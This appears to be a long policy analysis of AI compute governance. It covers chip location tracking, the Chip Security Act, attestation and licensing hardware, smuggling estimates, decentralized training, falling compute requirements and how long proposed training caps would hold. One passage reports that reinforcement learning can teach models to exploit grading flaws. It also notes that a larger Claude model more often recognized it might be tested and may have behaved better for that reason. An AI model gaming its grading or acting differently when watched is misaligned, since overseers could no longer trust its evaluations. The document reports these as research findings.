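A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also casts doubt on whether real-time tracking is feasible at scale. Nvidia's own rollout suggests that this doubt is too pessimistic, but the Singapore example still holds. The US Commerce Department has written separate rules on remote access to chips, and Nvidia said it was applying them worldwide.

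### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sold abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July the act was due to go into the Senate's annual defense bill, together with bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment.

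On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the three measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, it had not yet become law and its final text was not public.

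The committee's version would work slowly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, goes through its deadlines. If the president signed it in December 2026, they would fall as follows:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic security mechanism on exported chips | December 2027 |
| Sellers must report chips that fail the check, and signs of tampering | December 2027 |
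| Commerce finishes studying stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed 180 days for the first two steps and one year for the study. It also required Commerce to impose the stronger mechanisms ("shall"), while the later version only permits it ("may"). The basic mechanism can be signal delay or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and that nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the point about surprise visits is sound.

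The act would do much less than the plans to limit AI training require. It covers chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it leaves out chips in American data centers and most of those already abroad. It allows but does not require Commerce to record every exported chip's location and user, whereas MIRI wants a complete register within 120 days. The basic mechanism does not have to be able to disable chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, presents this as an advantage, stressing that location checks need no kill switch.

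The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it, but the company's announcement two weeks later fits Foster's account. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, which would be much closer to what Aguirre and the Compute Pause Button propose.

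### Attestation, licenses, network limits and seals

Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer which chip it is and which firmware it is running. The chip calculates a short mathematical summary of the firmware and signs it with its secret key. Any change to the firmware would change this summary, so the distant computer compares it with the summary of the approved version. Attestation makes other controls, such as location checks and licenses, more trustworthy because it can reveal whether the owner has replaced the code that performs them. By itself, it does not show whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

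Expiring licenses, like those in Aguirre's plan and the Compute Pause Button, require a chip to have a clock or an operation counter that its owner cannot reset. Somebody also has to guard the key that signs the licenses, because whoever held it could switch chips on or refuse to do so.

Network limits would slow training because chips exchange large amounts of data during it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. The eight H100s in a standard server can each exchange data with the others at up to 900 gigabytes a second, so moving 200 gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which MIRI's draft starts to treat chips as one cluster, the same transfer takes 64 seconds. Ordinary training repeats such an exchange after every small adjustment to the weights, so at the slower speed it would spend most of its time waiting.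 A finished model can run inside one server and send out only text, so a slow outside connection hardly affects it.

Tamper evidence is the simplest of the four. A seal or casing shows damage if anyone opens it, but someone has to inspect it. A more ambitious design erases the chip's keys when someone breaks in, which disables the chip without an inspection.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimated that robust versions of these features would take two to five years. Had serious work begun when it was published, they would have been ready between 2026 and 2029. But MIRI saw little progress by late 2025, and that year Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness rating to hardware that checks training licenses. If serious work started only now, the same estimate would give 2028 to 2031, which roughly matches the last deadline in the Chip Security Act. Chips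 with the new features would then still have to replace the old ones.

Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers governments a choice of checks that they could put in place in about a year. The checks are meant to show whether buyers obey export controls, which is easier than showing how much computing went into a model.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any required location feature could weaken the chips and the systems that depend on them. I expect the risk to vary a lot between controls.

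An attacker who gained control of a license system could do far more damage than one who gained control of a location check. A license system lets an outsider shut down a data center, whereas the software for a location check only has to answer a timed message.

### How many chips exist, and how many are missing

Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is already out of date. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which implies that Nvidia alone will add more than 22 million this year. The world's stock should therefore pass 40 million around the end of 2026, before subtracting chips that owners have retired.

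Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 across 2024 and 2025, equivalent to the chips in one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Both estimates fall within the range of 100,000 to a million that MIRI considered likely.

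The amount of smuggling is uncertain because undetected schemes can only be guessed at. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but the true number could be two or ten times as high, depending on what share has been caught. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a single case in which more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

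Chips go missing easily because they change hands often. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, mostly outside the United States, before it reaches its user. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also cites the Bureau of Industry and Security's tiny resources as a cause, and describes a crackdown as almost impossible.

If each equals one H100, 450,000 chips are a little over 2 percent of the 2025 world total, but that many H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in about six and a half days. The chips are not in one place, and most are presumably busy with ordinary work. Even so, a plan that depends on keeping hidden computing below 10^24 operations would start with far more hidden capacity than it allows.

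### Finding clusters without help from the chips

Governments can also look for the buildings that house the chips, though how well this works depends mostly on the buildings' size. The table assumes that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which is MIRI's 2025 price.

| H100s | Power | Cost of chips | What might reveal the cluster |
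|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $3.1 billion | Satellite images, power lines, cooling plant, company accounts |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | $310 million | Satellite images and electricity records |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $31 million | Sales records and informants; electricity records might help |
| 100 | 140 kW | $3.1 million | Sales records and informants |
| 16 | 22 kW | $500,000 | Owners' own reports and informants |

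The largest sites are hard to hide because a state would have to disguise a power supply large enough for a small city. Analysts can find a site with 10,000 chips but may not know that it holds AI chips, because it looks like any other data center. At around 1,000 chips, the building is no longer useful evidence, and finding the chips becomes ordinary police work.

Below 100 chips, I doubt that any affordable search would find most clusters.

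Newer chips also do more work per watt, so each row of the table will describe a more powerful cluster as time passes. Sales records are the only clue that does not become less useful in this way, provided officials count the computing power sold as well as the number of units.

### Checking what a known cluster is doing

After inspectors locate a cluster, they still have to check how its owner uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could do this for work on thousands of high-end chips without exposing one another's secrets. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features in the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, so that nobody has to trust the chip's designer. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

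Invented numbers can show why several layers help. If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But the first three layers work only on chips that inspectors know about. At a secret site, only the three human layers would remain, and the chance of missing a violation would rise to one in eight. Baker and colleagues also caution that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against deliberate attacks, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

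Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) were somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They found that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, some fairly soon and others only after investment and preparation. The two studies are compatible, because some facts are easier to verify than others. Inspectors could confirm early on that a declared data center is switched off or still has its chips. It is harder to confirm that a busy data center is not secretly training a model, and MIRI's agreement would require this if companies are to keep running their existing models.

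### Training across many sites

Rules based on cluster size assume that a large training run needs a large cluster. This is true of ordinary training, because the chips exchange data constantly. In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites but makes training somewhat less efficient.

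Large companies already train models across several data centers. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way in 2023, connecting the data centers with its own fast network. Such data centers are too big to hide, but splitting training across them weakens a limit like Miotti's, which applies to each data center separately.

Training over the public internet is on a much smaller scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents, which comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, has 72 billion weights and used about 1.1 trillion tokens:

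6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

That is among the largest public runs of this kind and roughly eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, but only about a thousandth the size of the largest conventional runs of 2025.

Whether decentralized training threatens a cap depends on how high the cap is. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations is some 2,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so decentralized training is no threat to it yet. MIRI's cap of 10^24 is only about twice that compute, and its monitoring threshold of 10^22 is far below it. Volunteers on the internet have therefore already shown that training on the scale MIRI is concerned with does not require one big building. However, they worked openly. A secret network would need many people or sites to cooperate without anyone talking. It would also need at least as many chips as a single site, so records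 of who bought chips remain useful even when satellites do not.

### Newer chips and Chinese chips

Controls should be able to cover a growing share of the world's AI computing power as new chips are sold. If Nvidia adds more than 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026, chips sold before 2026 will soon make up less than half of the total. Most of the new chips will support attestation, and a later generation could include licenses and network limits if governments ask for them soon enough. Designers need years to change a chip, so a decision in 2027 would mostly affect chips sold toward the end of the decade.

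Old chips could still be used without controls, though. One percent of the 2025 stock would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

Chips made in China are harder to control because American law cannot require them to have locks. One argument for selling American chips to China is that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on hardware that Washington can influence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found little support for this argument. Sales of Nvidia's H200 helped Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, but did not appear to change China's push to build its own hardware. The bills now before Congress would instead bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would keep more computing power out of China at first, but it would also leave a larger share of China's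 computing power outside any American control.

This gap may be tolerable under *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose chip controls are mainly about terrorists and rogue states, as long as China guards its own chips. A worldwide training cap would require closing it. China would have to build controls into Huawei's chips that American inspectors could check, or let inspectors follow the chips from the factory, as MIRI proposes. Neither government is likely to trust a lock that the other designed, which is a good reason to develop the attached monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe.

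## How fast the computing needed for a given ability is falling

Even perfectly enforced controls on every AI chip would only limit the number of operations a developer can use, and each year developers can build more capable AI with the same number. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. They differ so much partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things.

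### Threefold and sixfold

The threefold figure that MIRI used for its draft agreement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute a model needed to predict text with a given accuracy. The requirement halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The estimate is out of date because it covers only pre-training and ends before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

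Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Single benchmarks are a poor guide over several years, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The team therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting this formula to 1,324 scores:

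**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they assumed that

**C = k × ln(F) + q**

where F is training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and q is the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models q rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

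That result depends heavily on k, which is based on only 12 models. The first two Llama generations give yearly factors of five and four, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The team was suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They put the full range at 1 to 50. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, but the data are also consistent with threefold or twentyfold.

### Sixtyfold for developers who are catching up

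*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given ability level is falling. Scher measured ability by a model's average score on ten benchmarks and used mostly Epoch AI's estimates of compute. For each of a series of ability levels, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. After also considering other research, Scher estimated an overall fall of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

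The individual slopes range from twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another, where the data cover less than seven months. The method is also sensitive to mistakes because it selects the models with the lowest compute, and models with underestimated compute will often be among them. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold because of a few wrong entries.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a roughly 40-fold fall per year in the compute needed. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

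One critic thought the spread of results showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that the results depended on two famously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without those models and got estimates of 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection about them. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, which both make progress look faster than it is.

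DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 operations in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Even the critic, who thought the underlying progress would be slower, expected the compute needed for that score to fall nearly 13-fold. That is good reason to think a threefold fall is too low an estimate for catching up to an existing score.

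### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.8 months |

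Some of the difference comes from post-training, which has greatly improved benchmark scores and which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Another part comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Scher includes them, since anyone trying to catch up can distill existing models.

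The faster catch-up rate and the slower frontier rate answer different questions, and a training cap raises both. The catch-up rate applies to someone reproducing an ability that a leading model already has, because they can copy known methods and learn from that model's answers. For abilities beyond the strongest existing model, including superintelligence, there is no such model to learn from, so the frontier rate is probably a better guide, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

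The rate also depends on the scale of training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the published recipes and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per model. At that scale, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.9 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an even lower estimate for the core training algorithm, with total gains of less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and its tuning.

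### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the Claude figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities.

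The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but it does not cover every model. Vladimir Nesov, a reader of that post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, and that a still larger one due to start training in January 2027 might use about 1.5 × 10^27. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other laboratories may need larger runs.

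The disclosure is a problem for Aguirre's cap of 10^27. Most of the year's Claude models, including frontier ones, used no more than a tenth of that compute. The cap might still stop a model of the size Nesov expects next, and Aguirre would also count the compute of any larger model that had supplied training data. But a developer using 2026 methods can go well beyond the 2025 frontier while staying far below the cap.

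A cap of 10^26 would probably have stopped some of the largest models of 2026 and let most of the others through, and even that effect may not last. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 if AI keeps making research more productive.

Existing laws have the same problem, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOPs to define frontier models. IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold at that level can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most.

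MIRI's cap of 10^24 holds up better for now because it is a hundred times lower than 10^26. But the disclosure gives only an upper bound on the computing that the frontier models used. If some of them used 2 × 10^25, their successors would fit under the cap if they needed just 20 times less computing.

A single training run has become a small part of a laboratory's computing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest serves customers, but Kaplan also stressed that experiments, synthetic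 data and reinforcement learning need enormous amounts of computing, which is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Limits on how many chips a developer has may therefore remain effective longer than limits on the size of one run.

backslashN called the news "really bad" for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters, such as one that would let developers publish their methods on the theory that only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. Nesov replied that the damage to these plans depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If new methods had cut the compute for a Fable-class model to a third of an assumed 3 × 10^26 operations, it would still take 10^26, and a cluster that can do that within a month or so is hard to hide.

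### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set common limits based mainly on pre-training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. One clear advantage of loss over a count of operations is that it falls when methods improve, so a limit on loss would not go out of date just because the same model took less computing to train.

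Its main weakness is that it does not account for what happens after pre-training, as OpenAI's models show. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. 机器之心 reports that the testing organization METR found OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the index had not accelerated to match.

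Kaplan also worried that developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pre-training, because customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think a limit on loss would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down.

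A limit on pre-training might lead laboratories to build smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit flaws in its grading. Four Claude models given the same post-training misbehaved less the larger they were, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary. The largest model also recognized most often that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better partly for that reason.

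Kaplan proposes combining several measures and keeping loss as an early warning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the main ones: an ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also points to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

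Ability tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations, and they suit companies that have agreed to slow down together. They would be much less useful to an inspector enforcing a treaty, because a secret project would not report its scores. The tests also come only after training, which MIRI warned may be too late. A treaty would probably need both a compute limit to decide which training runs may start and ability tests to show when that limit has become too high.

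### Would a cap slow the fall?

All these rates come from years when training runs kept growing. There is some evidence that progress in methods depends on that growth. If so, a cap on training would also slow the fall in computing needed for a given ability, which is what threatens to make the cap ineffective.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

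The switch to transformers saved more computing the larger the model was. In experiments, the saving rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as models were trained to lower loss, and by extrapolation it was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Dividing compute better between model size and data also helped mainly in large training runs. At 2023 levels, about 10^22 operations, the total gain that could be accounted for was 3,360-fold, and these two changes supplied 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10^16 operations might have gained only 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for developers whose compute kept growing.

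If future inventions follow this pattern, freezing the size of training runs would slow the fall in compute requirements considerably. Researchers might also overlook inventions whose benefits appear only in large models. But even MIRI's cap of 10^24 is a hundred million times larger than 10^16 and leaves developers free to use nearly everything the field had learned by 2023. The experiments used models of at most 29 million weights and did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Omitting data matters because Patel and Han found that better data helped most, even in small models.

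*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is less encouraging about a cap. The ability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant. If so, a cap that stopped all growth in training runs would slow progress by a little under half, and the best legal models would still improve by the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in less than two years. This calculation assumes that methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

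A cap might also slow research by denying scientists the computing they need for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI cataloged 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. Half would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and to hardware equivalent to eight H100s.

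MIRI's draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, twice the eight that were enough for half the innovations, which helps to explain why it also bans the research. Those innovations may not account for half the progress, and published papers leave out many failed experiments. But a breakthrough can require little computing. Google's researchers trained the original transformer on a single machine with eight chips, though its greatest benefits appeared only later, in much larger models.

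### Abilities that come without a large training run

Better training methods are only one way for an actor with little computing power to gain a dangerous ability. A training cap affects each of the other ways differently.

Cheaper chips mainly help those who evade a cap. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years and better methods cut the computing needed sixfold a year, a given ability becomes about eight times cheaper to train each year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* points out that better programming can also shorten a run without reducing the number of operations, for example by keeping the chips busier. The operator of a small hidden cluster benefits from the shorter run.

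Distillation passes abilities from a large model to a small one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation, as developers use each new frontier model to train "mini" versions. Under a worldwide halt, the strongest existing models would remain the best ones to distill from, so distillation could spread their abilities for years but would help much less in going beyond them. Companies can limit distillation by restricting access to a model, though not once the weights are public.

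Anyone who can download a model's weights can use its abilities without training a model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap was still months rather than years. A government that wants to keep an ability away from terrorists therefore has very little time between the first model with that ability and the first one that anyone can download.

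Models can also gain ability by using more computing at inference, when they are run after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models improved ability about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would. A training cap covers the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the computing the model uses afterward.

Capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than computing power itself, at 4.6-fold a year compared with 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each unit of computing power could thus support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A company barred from training a better model could still run more copies of its old one, for longer, on the same hardware.

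### Who gains from efficiency

When training becomes cheaper, more people can build what only the leaders could build before. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They also described a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets the leaders get more from their own, much larger budgets. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as a rival keeps that ratio when both become ten times more efficient. If efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the larger developer's advantage may grow.

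*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that developers with the most compute tend to reach a dangerous ability first, which gives them and governments time to study it and build defenses before it spreads. How much time they get depends on how fast the compute needed for that ability falls. A group with a hundredth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about four years behind if the requirement fell threefold a year, but only 18 months behind if it fell 20-fold a year.

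That delay is most useful when defenders can act on what they learn. A company whose model finds serious flaws in widely used software can report them, but this works only if the owners install fixes before weaker models can find the same flaws. Biology is harder, because trials, manufacture and distribution could take months or years even if the leading AI designed a vaccine in days. Defenders also have to protect nearly everyone, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

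The performance effect offers no protection if the leader's own system is the danger, as MIRI expects the first superintelligence to be. Greater efficiency would then only let the leader build that system sooner.

A training cap also reduces the advantage that makes defense possible, because it holds back the developers who obey it while a secret project improves its methods and may add chips. If the largest legal run is 10^24 operations and the largest hidden one is 10^23, the legal developers have a tenfold lead. That lead equals about two years of progress if the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and about nine months if it falls 20-fold a year. Legal developers could also use larger existing models for defense, as MIRI's draft allows, but those models would improve little while the hidden project's kept improving.

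## How long each plan's limits could last

The five main plans need very different amounts of time. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of one to two years, while *A Narrow Path* calls for a halt of at least 20 years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff between superpowers that "is not meant to persist for decades", although its controls against terrorists have no end date. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has "unlimited duration". The table lists each plan under its lead author or organization.

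| | Aschenbrenner | Miotti | Hendrycks | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | China and other rivals | All developers and states | Superpowers through threats; terrorists and rogue states through denial | All developers | All developers and states, including non-members |
| Chip measures | Guarded data centers in the United States | Licenses above 10^17 FLOP/s and a limit on each site | Sales licenses, inspections, location checks, firmware locks | Remote permission for clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s | Register and inspection of clusters above 16 H100s |
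| Training cap | None | None, but a license above 10^25 FLOP | None | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Research limits | Secrecy | Ban on AI that develops AI | Secrecy | None | Ban on research toward superintelligence |
| Who can tighten the rules | US government | National boards of experts | Each government | International agency and its members | The United States and China together; the Director-General for 30 days |
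| Duration | One to two years of lead, then an open-ended bargain with other countries | At least 20 years | Some years for the standoff, no end for controls on terrorists | No end date | No end date, possibly decades |
| What the time is for | Safety work during the intelligence explosion | New institutions and a science of safe AI | A supervised path to superintelligence, and defenses against terrorists | Guarantees of safety | Alignment research and a supervised project |

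The Compute Pause Button is not in the table because its designers left both the limit and its duration to a governing body.

### One ability under each limit

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026. If L is the largest run that can go ahead and g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, the lifetime of a limit in years is

**T = ln(10^26/L) / ln(g)**

The next table uses the older threefold estimate, the central sixfold estimate for leading models, and the 20-fold estimate for developers who are catching up.

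| Largest run that can go ahead (L) | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP: Aguirre's cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP: Miotti's licensing threshold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 10^24 FLOP: MIRI's cap, or 1,000 H100s for a month | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP: 16 H100s for a year | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 10^22 FLOP: MIRI's monitoring threshold, or 16 H100s for a week | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |

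Aguirre's cap would never block an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, because it already permits ten times that much compute. It can only delay more demanding abilities. An ability that needs 10^29 FLOP today would come within the cap after 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, or after 2.6 years if it falls by a factor of six. The 10^26 ability would take the same time to come within MIRI's cap.

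The 20-fold column suits abilities that a leading model already has, and the slower rates suit superintelligence.

The last row favors MIRI's plan by assuming that the owner of a small hidden cluster stops after a week. At the two slower rates, an owner who ran the same chips for a year could train the ability about two to three and a half years sooner.

By the same formula, the ability would stay out of reach of a 10^24 run for 20 years only if the compute it requires fell by no more than 1.26-fold a year. That is a drop of about a fifth each year, compared with two thirds at a threefold rate. A five-year halt would hold with progress of up to 2.5-fold a year.

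### What the figures leave out

Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model. The largest models of 2025 were trained with about five times as much and were not superintelligent. For each factor of ten by which the dangerous amount exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the limits could last 2.1 years longer at the threefold rate and 1.3 years longer at the sixfold rate. Each factor of ten below 10^26 would shorten the times by the same amounts.

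The trends may also change. A cap on training could slow the search for better methods, as some of the evidence on scale suggests, and the easiest improvements may run out. Automated research could instead speed up progress. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speedup, which would compress a decade of AI development into a year. If that applied to training efficiency, the 4.2 years in the table would shrink to five months.

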